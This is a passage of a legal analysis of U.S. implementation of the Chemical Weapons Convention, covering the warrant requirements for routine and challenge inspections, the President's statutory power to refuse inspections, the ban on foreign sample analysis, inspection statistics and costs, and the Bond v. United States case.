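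Suppose a company in Louisiana made 450 tonnes of phosgene last year and declared it. The Technical Secretariat's computer selects the plant, and the Secretariat gives the United States 120 hours' notice of an inspection. The National Authority takes the full six hours it is allowed to notify the company, and the company takes the four hours it is allowed before refusing. Its managers may be worried about trade secrets or just short of staff that week, but the reason makes no legal difference.

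The government then has about 110 hours to get a warrant before the team is due, and it does not have to allege that the company did anything wrong. Its strongest evidence is the company's declaration of production above 200 tonnes, which makes the site subject to inspection and satisfies item B. The Secretariat's notice supports item F. Federal records show that inspectors have not visited the plant this year and that this visit would be the twelfth of its kind in the country. The official adds a list of buildings and records, a start time, and the treaty's 24-hour limit.

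If the plant had made only 150 tonnes, the application would fail. The company would still have to declare that amount, but the site would not be open to routine inspection, so the official could not truthfully swear to item B.

Now suppose the plant made 450 tonnes but the inspection would be the country's 21st of its kind that year. The official would have to swear that the inspection would not take the national total above 20, which would be false. The warrant must contain the same statement, so no judge could properly issue one, however dangerous the chemical, although the owner could still consent to the inspection.

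The treaty has its own ceiling of 20 for these sites, so the Secretariat should not propose a 21st visit. The Act's limit would matter if the Secretariat miscounted or the CWC's members agreed to raise the ceiling. American owners could then refuse the extra inspections until Congress amended the statute.

Item E is loosely drafted in two ways. It refers to "the number of routine inspections in the United States", which could be read to include inspections of Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 plants, though the treaty's ceiling does not count them. It also fixes the number at 20, while the treaty's ceiling is lower for a country with fewer than 340 declared sites. With 200 sites, the treaty would allow 13 inspections. An owner facing the 14th could not rely on item E, and would depend on the judge treating the treaty's ceiling as one of the selection procedures in item F.

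### The gap for initial inspections

For these rules, the U.S. Code defines a routine inspection as one "other than an 'initial inspection'". An initial inspection is the first visit to a newly declared plant, when inspectors usually help draft an agreement on how later visits will run. The Commerce rules provide for an initial inspection within 200 days of a new Schedule 1 production facility's initial declaration, and within a year at a new Schedule 2 site. Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites have only routine inspections, so leaving initial inspections out of the definition affects the plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals.

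The owner of a new Schedule 2 plant may refuse an initial inspection, because the right to withhold consent covers every CWC inspection. But the detailed warrant procedure applies only to routine and challenge inspections. For an initial inspection, the Act contains only a general sentence that the government may seek a search warrant after giving notice. That sentence does not list the facts the government must prove or require the judge to issue the warrant promptly.

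The Bureau of Industry and Security fills the gap with rules under which it will seek administrative warrants for both initial and routine inspections, "as provided by the Act". Whether the Act provides for them in initial inspections is open to argument. A judge would probably fall back on *Barlow's* and grant the warrant, since a rule that inspectors visit every new plant of a certain type is about as neutral as a selection plan can be. But the company could argue that the Act doesn't authorize the warrant, which the phosgene maker in Louisiana could not. Initial inspections also don't count toward the limits in item E.

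### The criminal warrant for a challenge inspection

Following condition 28, the Act requires a criminal search warrant for any challenge inspection that the owner refuses. Officials must give the judge the accusing government's evidence or reasons, the Technical Secretariat's information about why it is inspecting the site, and any other evidence that someone has violated the Act, which made private possession of chemical weapons a crime. The warrant must list the areas, documents, equipment and computers that the team may examine.

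Hersey and Ventura had argued that the Constitution required this criminal standard. They thought an administrative warrant could not work because a challenge inspection singles out one building, can extend to almost everything in it, and has little chance of finding chemicals that the owner can easily move. They also thought officials would almost never meet the criminal standard. Because Congress adopted it, that concern now matters more than their constitutional argument.

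The 1997 bill let officials apply for a warrant before asking the owner for consent. The enacted Act requires them to give notice first. In a challenge inspection, they must therefore start by telling a suspected criminal about the accusation, which detectives with good evidence of a nerve agent laboratory would not normally do.

### A warehouse and an anonymous tip

Suppose a foreign government asks for a challenge inspection of a rented warehouse in New Jersey for which no one has ever filed a declaration. An anonymous caller has told its embassy that the tenant is storing ingredients for mustard gas. The OPCW gives the United States the minimum 12 hours' notice, and the tenant refuses consent.

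The test for probable cause comes from *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide from all the circumstances whether there is a fair probability of finding evidence in the place described. The informant's truthfulness and how he learned the facts both count. An unnamed caller who gives no details leaves a judge little basis for assessing either, and the foreign government can't vouch for someone it has never met. Hersey and Ventura conclude that a judge would have to deny the warrant or ignore the Fourth Amendment.

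Hersey and Ventura are right about the bare tip, but *Gates* is more helpful to investigators than they allow. The police in that case had an anonymous letter saying that a woman would drive to Florida and that her husband would fly down and drive the car back full of drugs. The Court held that the letter alone did not establish probable cause, but that it was enough once investigators had watched the couple make much of the predicted journey. Hersey and Ventura describe the letter itself as having established probable cause. Probable cause in New Jersey would therefore depend on what the FBI could confirm before the treaty's deadline.

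The deadline is 108 hours after the team lands, or 120 hours after notice is given if the notice is the minimum 12 hours. The National Authority chooses when to notify the tenant, so before he learns of the accusation, agents can trace chemical purchases, question suppliers and former employees, and look at the building from the street. The inspectors may reach the perimeter as late as 48 hours after the notice and must be able to start collecting data there within another 12 hours. If an instrument on public land outside the fence then detected a chemical that forms when mustard gas breaks down, the government would have about 60 hours left to take the result to a judge. A tip that named a supplier and a delivery date might well lead to a warrant in that time, but one that gave only an address probably would not.

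Secret intelligence is a different problem, because an American judge can't rely on evidence that neither he nor the FBI has seen. Suppose the accusing government has recorded the tenant offering the chemicals for sale but tells the OPCW only that it has reliable information. The treaty requires the government to supply "all appropriate information", but it can decide that the recording is not appropriate to share.

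If the accusing government gave the recording to Washington, an agent could describe it in an affidavit, and the tenant would not see it at the *ex parte* stage. The recording could be exposed later, because a defendant on trial can challenge the warrant and ask for the evidence behind it. A close ally might accept that risk, but it would probably have called the FBI in the first place. A rival government that suspected Washington of protecting the tenant would be much less willing to hand over its source.

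Hersey and Ventura also doubted that a warrant could be specific enough, since the accusing government need not identify the rooms or objects it wants to inspect. This is a smaller obstacle because American officials write the application, and "thiodiglycol, mixing equipment and records of their purchase" is a usable description if there is probable cause to expect to find them.

### Whether the warrant rule defeats challenge inspection

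With enough evidence for a criminal search warrant, the FBI could search the warehouse without foreign inspectors. A challenge inspection can therefore go ahead over an owner's objection only where American police could already act alone. Challenge inspections exist for cases in which another government doesn't trust the host country to investigate its own people, and in those cases the accusing government is least likely to share the evidence a judge would need.

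Hersey and Ventura concluded that the treaty's constitutional clause could not save the inspection system, because other members would assume that a government refusing entry was hiding something. They thought the host could offer only its own assurances instead of entry, and a government that believed those assurances would not have asked for an inspection.

Supporters of the treaty replied that the negotiators wrote the clause for this situation, which answers the legal objection but not the suspicion.

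The host can offer information as well as assurances. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Challenge inspections* (2011) requires a person or facility covered by the CWC regulations to supply relevant information within five working days when another CWC member asks the United States to clarify a compliance concern. That is too slow once an inspection team is on its way, but governments can request clarification before they request an inspection.

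Hersey and Ventura also expected most businesses to refuse. But an innocent firm that another country has accused of hiding poison gas has good reasons to let the inspectors in. Among other reasons, refusing could damage its reputation and would probably draw the FBI's attention. If the firm consents, the treaty's rules on managed access still limit what it must reveal.

The treaty is also mainly a promise about what governments do. A secret American weapons program would most likely use government land or money, and no owner's Fourth Amendment rights protect a federal arsenal. Hersey and Ventura's objection does hold for a privately owned plant working secretly for the government. Its owner could refuse inspection, officials could bring the judge a weak warrant application, and other countries could not tell the refusal from an honest one. At most, Congress could have lowered the warrant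 standard and risked having the courts strike it down.

### What inspectors may examine

Unless a warrant or an agreement about the facility provides otherwise, an inspection may extend to everything on the premises that relates to compliance with the CWC, including records, processes, controls and vehicles. The U.S. Code excludes data on finances, prices, sales and marketing (apart from shipments), personnel, research and patents, as well as data kept for environmental or workplace safety rules. It also excludes people and vehicles entering the site, and people and personal passenger cars leaving it.

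All of these exclusions apply "unless required by the Convention", which makes them much weaker. A laboratory that makes a few hundred grams of a Schedule 1 chemical for research must account for what happened to it, and its experimental notes may be the only record. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security rules, a facility must show inspectors any documents it used to prepare its declaration, as well as records of declared chemicals moving through the site. A company that wants to keep inspectors out of its research files therefore has good reason to base its declarations on other records.

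### No waiver for contracts or benefits

The day before the Senate's final vote in 1997, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organization, published *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Moore 1997), a list of objections to the treaty. Moore acknowledged that the negotiators had added warrants but argued that federal contractors "would not have the right to object" and could face searches without a warrant. Condition 28 made no exception for contractors, but his worry still had some basis, because Tanzman and Connolly had proposed getting contractors' consent in advance, and the 1991 Defense Nuclear Agency study had considered getting advance consent through licenses to hold scheduled chemicals.

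Section 6712 bars the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right for purposes related to the CWC as a condition of a federal contract or benefit. A license is probably a benefit in this sense. Congress also added a separate protection for contractors to the law on federal purchasing. The government can still ask a defense contractor to consent to each inspection, but it can no longer make consent to CWC inspections a term of the next contract, which would have been the simplest way to deal with a reluctant company at a site like Magna. The ban does not cover inspections under other treaties.

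### Suing for a stolen secret

Moore also complained that inspectors could take trade secrets without compensation, and Rotunda made the same complaint the following year. Section 6713 lets a company sue the United States for any taking of its property by an OPCW employee or an American official. These suits go to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. The Act treats an inspector's conduct as action by the United States for a public purpose, so the government can't avoid paying on the grounds that it didn't employ the inspector. Companies can also sue in the federal district courts for torts, such as damage caused by carelessness. The government can't claim sovereign immunity, the rule that a government can't be sued without its permission, in either kind of suit.

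A company must give the National Authority a year's notice before suing for a taking, and the National Authority must spend that year seeking redress through diplomacy and other means. In court, the company must then make an initial showing that someone from the OPCW divulged or took its confidential information without authorization. If it does, the government has the burden of disproving the claim.

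That shift helps a company most in the case that had worried Rotunda, where a foreign competitor starts using the company's process some time after an inspection and nobody can question the inspector. Under the U.S. Code, the court must consider several facts, including "the emergence of technology elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection". The company doesn't need a confession from an inspector living abroad, and if the inspector won't talk, the government will have trouble proving that he was not the source.

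The government can then try to recover the money. It may sue the inspector's country if he acted at that country's direction and the country refuses to reimburse the United States. It must impose sanctions for at least ten years on the inspector and on any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak. A country that did the same faces at least five years of sanctions, unless it pays or the President waives them for national security reasons.

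To obtain a remedy under section 6713, the company must show that someone divulged or took its information without authorization. If an inspector properly saw a process and properly reported it to The Hague, and the company lost customers merely because they disliked the publicity, it would probably have no remedy under that section.

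## 1998: the President's power to refuse an inspection

The warrant procedure applies when a private owner objects to an inspection that the federal government wants. The government can also block an inspection itself. Under section 307 of the 1998 Act, now 22 U.S.C. § 6727, the President "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" if he "determines that the inspection may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. He can do so even if the owner wants the inspection, for example to clear its name.

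### How far the power reaches

The threshold is low because the inspection only has to be a possible threat to national security interests, which section 6727 does not define. The provision on rejecting individual inspectors refers to the President's "reasonable belief", but section 6727 does not. Congress also didn't require him to give reasons or to tell it that he had refused. He must send Congress an annual report on inspections "made" under the treaty, but that wording does not cover inspections he refused.

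The clause covers every kind of site and probably every kind of inspection. Congress did not limit it to challenge inspections, although most discussion of it has been about those. Congress also used the word "request" for routine visits. Under the U.S. Code, an agreement with the OPCW about how inspectors will visit a particular plant may not limit the owner's right to refuse an "inspection request", and most such agreements concern routine inspections.

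The President's power to refuse an inspection matters most at government sites. A private owner could already insist on a warrant, but before 1998 the government had no comparable ground for keeping inspectors out of its own laboratories.

Section 6727 opens with the words "Consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons". This phrase could be a preamble with no legal effect, or it could limit the President's power, for example by making it unlawful to refuse an inspection in order to hide a nerve agent stockpile. The second reading is better because courts try to give every phrase in a statute some effect. The limit is still loose, because it refers only to an objective, while elsewhere in the Act Congress required officials to act in accordance with "the provisions of the Convention". A President could support the abolition of chemical weapons and still think that a particular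 inspection was too dangerous.

It is also unclear who could enforce the limit. A foreign government could not rely on the treaty in an American court, because the CWC is not self-executing. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the main statute on judicial review of federal agencies does not cover the President. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), it declined to review how the President had used discretion given to him by Congress. In practice, the President would decide for himself what the opening words require.

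### Whether a refusal would breach the treaty

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges each member to accept challenge inspections anywhere on its territory. The host has the right and the duty to demonstrate its compliance, but it cannot refuse an inspection.

Only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, and doing so takes a three-quarters majority of all 41 members, or 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. A government facing a malicious request would have 12 hours to persuade 31 other governments to reject it.

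If the President refused an inspection outright after the Council had let it proceed, he would almost certainly put the United States in breach. The best defense would come from paragraph 41 of Part X, which contains the clause on constitutional obligations and also lets a host take the measures it needs to protect national security "under managed access". The Energy Department could use that right to cover a weapon component or keep the team out of one room, but not easily to keep the team off the site entirely, because managed access is a way of conducting an inspection. Section 6727 also doesn't require the President to offer the other evidence that a host must provide when it limits access.

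The United States was able to negotiate a broader right in an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the U.S. exclusion for nuclear sites is based on Article 1(b) of that agreement.

Amy Smithson, a chemical weapons specialist at the Henry L. Stimson Center, argued in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, a 1998 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that the clause directly contradicted the American promise to accept challenge inspections. This is a little too strong, because section 6727 allows the President to refuse an inspection but never requires him to, so he can always obey both the statute and the treaty. He would breach the treaty if he used the power to block an inspection that it required.

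### Why the statute would still prevail at home

American courts give treaties and federal statutes equal rank. If the two conflict, the courts apply the newer one (the later-in-time rule). In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), merchants who imported sugar from the Dominican Republic argued that a treaty entitled it to the same duty-free entry as Hawaiian sugar. The Supreme Court rejected that reading of the treaty. It added that even if the merchants were right, the tariff law would control because Congress had passed it after the treaty.

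The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and Congress enacted section 6727 in October 1998, so American officials could lawfully follow the President's refusal. Courts would not need the later-in-time rule to reach that result, because the rule settles conflicts with treaties that judges apply directly, and the Convention is not one of them.

The later statute does not change what the United States owes other countries. Under a long-standing rule, recorded in Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a government can't use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972) illustrates both rules. The United Nations Security Council had banned trade with the white minority government of Rhodesia, and the United States was bound by the ban. Congress then passed a law that let American companies import Rhodesian chrome. A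 federal appeals court agreed that Congress had disregarded the country's treaty commitments, but said Congress had the power to do so and the courts could not stop the imports.

Judges look for ways to avoid such a conflict. In 1988 a federal court in New York refused to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the United Nations under a new antiterrorism law, because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to override the UN headquarters agreement. A court could hardly read section 6727 the same way, because Congress wrote it specifically for inspections under this treaty and applied it to "any facility".

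The other members could respond to a refusal by suspending some American rights in the OPCW or by taking the matter to the United Nations, where the United States has a veto in the Security Council. They might also do very little. Koplow (2013) describes how the United States and Russia both failed to destroy their chemical weapons by the treaty's final deadline of April 2012. When it became clear that they would miss it, the other members asked for more reports and kept inspecting, but imposed no penalty. That episode is only a rough guide, because a government that is late but admits inspectors can show how much of its stockpile is left, and one that refuses them can't offer the same reassurance.

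### Objections to inspectors and the ban on sending samples abroad

Congress added two narrower limits on inspections. The treaty clearly permits the first but probably not the second.

The first concerns the President's right to object to individual inspectors. Under § 6723 of the U.S. Code, he must give "great weight" to his reasonable belief that a person has taken part in a group involved in terrorism, has done something that would be a felony in the United States, or would pose a risk to the country's national security or "economic well-being". No court may review his objection. A year earlier, the Senate had struck the condition that would have barred all inspectors from certain countries. The 1998 Act doesn't mention nationality, but a President who thought every inspector from Iran was an economic risk could object to each of them.

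The treaty allows the President to reject an inspector if he does so early enough. *Still Rudderless* (Smithson, 1999) points out that a government does not have to explain the rejection. It may also object to an inspector it has already accepted, but the objection takes 30 days to take effect. Once the Secretariat has announced an inspection, the host can't remove people from the team. A President who used his unreviewable power to reject an inspector on arrival at the airport would therefore break the treaty, even though American law allows it.

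The right has a drawback even when governments use it properly. Smithson observes that an inspector whom several countries reject would be confined to headquarters. Inspectors know this, and it may make them less candid when they write about a host, especially since the OPCW's members had also arranged for hosts to copy the inspectors' notebooks.

The second limit is the ban on foreign analysis of samples. Under § 6724 of the U.S. Code, no sample taken in the United States during a CWC inspection may go to a laboratory outside American territory. Congress thereby wrote into law what had been only a presidential promise under Condition 18. The President cannot waive the ban, and neither can a company that wants a foreign laboratory to clear it. The ban applies at both federal and private sites.

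Under the treaty, the OPCW's Director-General chooses the outside laboratory. At least two American laboratories, at Edgewood in Maryland and Lawrence Livermore in California, have held the OPCW's approval, so in some cases he could satisfy both the treaty and the statute by using them. But if he chose a Swiss or a Finnish laboratory, the statute would require the United States to refuse, and the treaty has no exception for that.

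Inspectors carry their own instruments and rarely need outside analysis, which matters most when those instruments can't settle the question. Smithson explains that the inspectors' database of chemicals was incomplete and that member governments had insisted on restricting what their equipment could show. A full laboratory could identify a compound that the field equipment had missed. If that compound came from an American site, only an American laboratory could examine it, and a country that suspected an American cover-up would have little reason to trust the result.

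American officials thought they could reduce the problem by giving the OPCW a mobile laboratory developed by the Defense Department. Smithson thought this was unlikely to work. The member governments would have to approve the laboratory as inspection equipment, and many of them had already voted to make the inspectors' existing equipment less capable. The laboratory also lacked OPCW accreditation, so other countries would not have to accept its findings. She added that American officials would certainly question a suspected cheater's analysis of its own samples.

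### The case for the refusal clause

The main argument for section 6727 is that some federal work is too secret to allow any foreign visitor. Managed access protects a document in a safe or a machine under a sheet, but it works less well if the size of a building, the layout of its power supply or the fact that certain people work there would reveal the program. Critics fairly replied that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which had the most to hide and had spent years preparing for inspectors, had already accepted the treaty's inspection terms.

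Supporters also wanted protection against abusive requests. According to Smithson, some officials in the Clinton administration called the clause "boilerplate" that would protect the country from frivolous challenges. She answered that the treaty already had ways to deter and punish abuse. It does, but the Council needs 31 votes within 12 hours to block an inspection, which is a demanding requirement. It can make an abusive accuser pay only after the inspection, when the inspectors may already have seen what the accuser wanted them to see. The administration's argument is therefore stronger than Smithson allowed, but it justifies only a narrow power. Congress could have required the President, before refusing an inspection, to find that managed access would not be enough and to offer the accuser some other evidence.

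Other officials said the clause was harmless because no President would use it. Pete Domenici, a Republican senator from New Mexico, told the Senate in May 1998 that if nobody intended to use the clause, including it "merely opens the door for other nations to follow our lead".

In *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?* (2001), the weapons analyst Jonathan Tucker wrote that the administration had accepted the implementing legislation as part of a deal with Senate leaders to win ratification. The history of the bills is consistent with that. In 1997 the House and the Senate both passed versions containing the clause that let the President refuse an inspection, but the measure died over an unrelated House addition. Section 237 of another bill, H.R. 2709, contained the same power, according to the summary on Voteview, a database of congressional votes. That bill also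 imposed sanctions on foreign companies that helped Iran build missiles. Congress passed it in the spring of 1998, and Clinton vetoed it because of the sanctions. The clause became law as part of a huge spending bill, which the Senate approved by 65 votes to 29.

The chemical industry does not seem to have been behind section 6727. Smithson says the industry had called the treaty's inspections reasonable and had not asked for the exemptions. If Tucker is right about the deal, Congress wrote the section largely to satisfy senators who distrusted the treaty. Satisfying them helped the administration get the statute it needed, but that doesn't make the section good policy.

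### Reciprocity and the foreign copies

The strongest objection to this power is that the United States wanted to use challenge inspections against other countries. The U.S. Senate declared in the conditions it attached in 1997 that the treaty served American interests only if every member was in "strict compliance". Condition 13 required the President to seek a challenge inspection "on an urgent basis" if he found persuasive information that another member was violating the treaty in a way that threatened American security. Eighteen months later, Congress gave him the power to refuse the same kind of inspection at home. A government facing an American request could cite that power, in section 6727, to justify its own refusal.

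Iran or Russia would not have a valid legal defense for refusing an inspection, since an American statute can't change their duties under the treaty. But the OPCW relies on its members to put pressure on a government that keeps inspectors out, and the United States would find it awkward to lead that effort. For this reason, Tucker thought the refusal clause was the most damaging of the three American exemptions. The other two were the sample ban and a provision that reduced the number of plants that had to report. Industry and government representatives had informally agreed with other countries that the reporting rules should cover mixtures containing 30 percent or more of a Schedule 3 chemical, but Congress raised the figure to 80 percent.

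In April 1997, Joseph Biden presented the sample condition as a protection for American companies. By May 1998, Smithson reports, he was telling the Senate that the exemption "opens a huge loophole" for countries that might violate the treaty. Both descriptions were accurate, because withholding samples from foreign laboratories protects companies' formulas from foreign competitors but also denies those laboratories evidence.

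Some evidence suggests that other countries copied the exemptions, but it is thin. According to Smithson, two governments had told José Bustani, the OPCW's Director-General, by 1998 that they would adopt the sample ban. Smithson relied on a newspaper report that did not name the governments. Tucker wrote three years later that India and Russia had "initiated steps" to duplicate American provisions, but did not say which provisions or whether either country had put them into law.

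Smithson had better evidence of countries copying American behavior during inspections. Russia and South Korea repeated, almost word for word, the American reasons for limiting how inspectors marked and sampled chemical munitions. India objected to weighing equipment after American officials had refused to let inspectors weigh large containers of chemical agent. She relied partly on anonymous interviews, and governments with weapons to hide may have resisted inspectors anyway. Still, the repeated wording is hard to explain unless Russia and South Korea were watching what the United States did.

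Tucker doubted that Congress would repeal all three exemptions. He suggested that President George W. Bush could instead promise not to use the refusal power while in office, so that the United States could request a challenge inspection without another country claiming the same right to refuse. Such a promise would have been easy to make, but it would not have bound the next President, or Bush himself in a crisis.

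No President had blocked a challenge inspection by 2001, because no member had yet requested one anywhere. Tucker wrote that year that a future President might "never" invoke the power to block one. It is harder to tell from the public record whether a President has refused a routine inspection, since the President could do so without announcing it.

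## Since 1999: how the inspection law has worked and where it was used again

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but OPCW inspectors did not enter a private American chemical plant until May 2000. After Congress passed the 1998 Act, the government still needed an executive order, regulations and data from hundreds of companies before the OPCW could choose a site.

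The treaty gave each new member 30 days to declare its industrial sites, so the United States was almost three years late when it submitted its first declarations in March 2000. By that May, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000), the OPCW had carried out more than 300 industrial inspections in other countries. Some were at foreign subsidiaries of American companies that had not yet been inspected at home.

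### Executive Order 13128 and the Commerce Department's rules

President Clinton divided the work in Executive Order 13128 of June 25, 1999, which the U.S. Code reproduces. The order gave the Commerce Department the tasks that most affect private owners: writing the regulations, obtaining and executing warrants, and running penalty proceedings. It also let several departments, including Defense, help private plants prepare for inspectors, roughly what the Senate had asked for in condition 21. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company that objects to how officials use these powers has to rely on the 1998 Act or the Constitution.

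The Bureau of Export Administration, renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002, proposed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999) in July, and they took effect in interim form on December 30. The rules apply to private facilities but exclude Defense and Energy Department sites, including those that contractors operate. They therefore cover a company's own commercial plants but not a government weapons laboratory that it runs.

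Companies now follow the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*. When Commerce writes to request a company's consent, it also asks whether the company wants help preparing. If so, American officials arrive before the inspectors. The company then briefs the inspectors for up to three hours, which don't count toward the inspection's time limit, and usually drives them around the site before they look at equipment and records.

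The company has to tell the American escorts, called the host team, which information is confidential, or they will not treat it as such. One suggested way to protect a sensitive machine is to "hide in place", which means leaving it where it stands and planning a route that doesn't draw attention to it.

In the early years, the host team had six to eight people from Commerce and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, plus the FBI agent required by the 1998 Act. This was a large team for a one-day visit to a solvent plant, and in 2006 Commerce planned to send one or two fewer people.

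The Act set a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for willfully impeding an authorized inspection and counted each further day as a new violation. Knowingly impeding an inspection can also lead to up to a year in prison. The Commerce Department can take away a company's right to export for violating the ban on chemical weapons, but not for obstructing inspectors alone. Losing that right would hurt most chemical firms far more than the fine.

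### How many inspections there have been

The government has not published a complete series of yearly figures. The totals below come from Commerce documents and cover industrial sites only.

| Period | Inspections |
|---|---|
| May 2000 to February 2006 | 67 |
| February 2006 to November 2008 | 33, for a total of 100 |
| One recent year, reported in 2025 | 21 |

Commerce had expected 18 inspections in the last eight months of 2000. Over the whole period to 2008, inspections averaged about one a month, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Hosts Ceremony Marking Completion of 100 Industry Inspections* (2008). The bureau's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* (2025), which justifies the paperwork to the White House budget office, gives the figure of 21 inspections but not the year they took place.

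Congress should have better numbers, because the U.S. Code's *Annual report on inspections* requires the President to report to it each year, in classified and unclassified versions, how many inspections took place on American territory. But the main text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, which covers the bureau's export control work in detail, does not give a figure for chemical inspections.

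The type of plant inspected also changed. In 2000, the program's first year, nearly all the inspections were initial inspections of Schedule 2 plants. The detailed warrant procedure in the 1998 Act doesn't cover initial inspections, so it applied to almost none of that year's inspections. By 2005, 70 percent of inspections were at Schedule 3 plants, where the procedure applies in full.

The recent figure of 21 inspections makes another drafting problem more likely to matter. The treaty's annual ceiling of 20 does not count inspections at Schedule 2 plants, and some of the 21 were at such plants, so the OPCW probably stayed within it. But the Act words its limit more loosely. If a judge read that limit to include Schedule 2 plants, the owner of a Schedule 3 plant could refuse the 21st routine inspection of the year, and the government could not get a warrant for it.

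### Refusals, warrants and challenge inspections

It is not publicly known whether any American owner has refused an OPCW inspection. There is no known published count of refusals, and no known court decision on a warrant under the 1998 Act. The annual report to Congress must describe disrupted or delayed inspections in other countries, but the statute doesn't require the same information about inspections in the United States.

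The evidence suggests that refusals have been rare, if there have been any. Wingfield and Coyne (2002), in *Constitutional & Policy Issues Regarding Domestic U.S. Enforcement*, called voluntary compliance with routine inspections "non-problematic", though they wrote only two years after the inspections began. A five-year review published by the Bureau of Industry and Security in February 2006 discusses several difficulties with inspections but mentions no refusals or warrants. This is weak evidence, because the agency wanted to show that the program worked, and officials can apply for a warrant without telling the owner.

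Companies have good reasons to consent to inspections. The owner of a declared plant would gain very little by refusing, since the government could expect to get an administrative warrant within days. The Commerce Department also worked hard to make inspections easier on companies. By February 2006 it had hosted 67 inspections and made 81 visits to help plants prepare.

The disputes that did occur were between American escorts and OPCW inspectors, who disagreed several times in the first eighteen months about how much of a plant the treaty let inspectors see. The solutions were the tour of the site and clearer guidance on where a "plant site" ends. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections*, the boundary depends mainly on who controls operations, including the budget and production planning. A company with several independent businesses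 behind one fence can declare only the business that makes the relevant chemicals, which keeps a routine inspection out of the others.

No challenge inspection had taken place in the United States or anywhere else by May 2004, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and no member is known to have requested one since. Governments that accused Syria of using chemical weapons after it joined the treaty in 2013 relied on special OPCW fact-finding missions instead. The criminal warrant rule has therefore never been applied in the kind of case it was written for, and the President has never had a challenge inspection to refuse. American law can't be the main reason for the lack of requests, since none are known for countries without such a law either. But Hersey and Ventura's prediction that the warrant rule would cripple challenge inspections remains untested.

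### How the predictions of 1997 turned out

Both sides in the Senate overestimated how many businesses would be affected. Opponents had cited about 8,000 companies and supporters about 2,000 facilities. In February 2006, a little over 640 plant sites had to file declarations, and 97 percent of those were open to inspection. Companies that only import or export the listed chemicals may also have to report, so the number of businesses with some paperwork was higher. Congress had also reduced the total by exempting many Schedule 3 mixtures, an exemption the senators could not have known about in 1997.

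Jon Kyl's estimates of cost were much further off:

| | Kyl's estimate in 1997 | Later Commerce figures |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to a company of an inspection | $200,000 to $500,000 | About $24,000 on average in 2006; $11,928 in 2025 |
| Cost to a company of the forms | $50,000 to $70,000 | 2.5 to 11.9 hours of work, or about $140 to $670 |

Companies must report their inspection costs to Commerce within 90 days, so the averages in the first row come from the inspected firms themselves. The 2025 statement also uses a much higher estimate of 577 hours of work per inspection, which it attributes to practice inspections held before the rules took effect. At the statement's hourly rate, that comes to about $32,600, still less than a sixth of Kyl's lowest figure.

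The estimate for the forms is less reliable. It comes from a trial with nine companies, only two of which tested the Schedule 3 form, and it values their time at a federal employee's wage. It also applies to a company that already knows the rules. A small firm working out in 2000 whether it had to file could easily have spent more on a lawyer than on the form. Even so, Commerce received no comments when it asked the public in March 2025 about renewing the paperwork.

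Kyl had also estimated the federal government's cost at $150 million to $200 million a year. Commerce now spends about $940,000 a year on declarations and industrial inspections, including the FBI's share of the inspections. Inspecting private industry accounts for very little of Kyl's estimate, but this doesn't disprove his figure, which may have covered military sites and contributions to the OPCW.

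Espionage is harder to assess. In November 2008 Commerce said that the first 100 inspections had caused "no reported loss" of confidential business information. That does not show that nothing leaked, because a company might not notice a theft or might not connect it to an inspection years earlier. There is no known published decision on a claim for stolen secrets under the 1998 Act. Inspectors also had few chances to learn a process from a sample. By February 2006 they had taken samples in only two industrial inspections worldwide, neither of them in the United States, and the 2025 statement refers to one American inspection that included sampling. No public evidence shows that Helms's picture of inspectors carrying off chemicals and company files has come true.

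Condition 9 requires a yearly certification on Schedule 1 chemicals, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) was still inviting comments for it. According to the 2025 statement, no private American plant makes enough of these chemicals to be a declared facility, so inspectors have no reason to visit the part of the industry that the certification concerns.

### *Bond v. United States* and the limits of the criminal ban

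The 1998 Act reached the Supreme Court in a case unrelated to inspections. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond took an arsenic compound from the chemical company where she worked and bought potassium dichromate, a toxic chemical used in printing photographs, from Amazon. Between November 2006 and June 2007, she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and doorknob. Haynes usually saw the chemicals and avoided them, but she once burned her thumb, which she treated with water.

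The local police did little, but postal inspectors set up cameras and caught Bond. Federal prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. The chemical weapon charge was easy to prove because the Act uses the treaty's broad definition of a chemical weapon. Bond pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

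She argued that the Constitution leaves ordinary assaults to the states and that the President's signing a treaty could not give Congress power over them. The government had given up any argument based on Congress's power over interstate commerce, so it defended the ban as a way of carrying out the treaty. That defense made *Missouri v. Holland*, the 1920 migratory bird case, central to the dispute. The appeals court relied on it to uphold her conviction.

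In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, avoided the constitutional question by reading the statute narrowly. On the government's reading, he wrote, a parent who thought about killing the family goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of a serious federal crime. Congress normally leaves local crime to the states, so he reasoned that a court should not read a federal law to cover it unless Congress has clearly said so, and he found no such clear statement in the chemical weapons statute.

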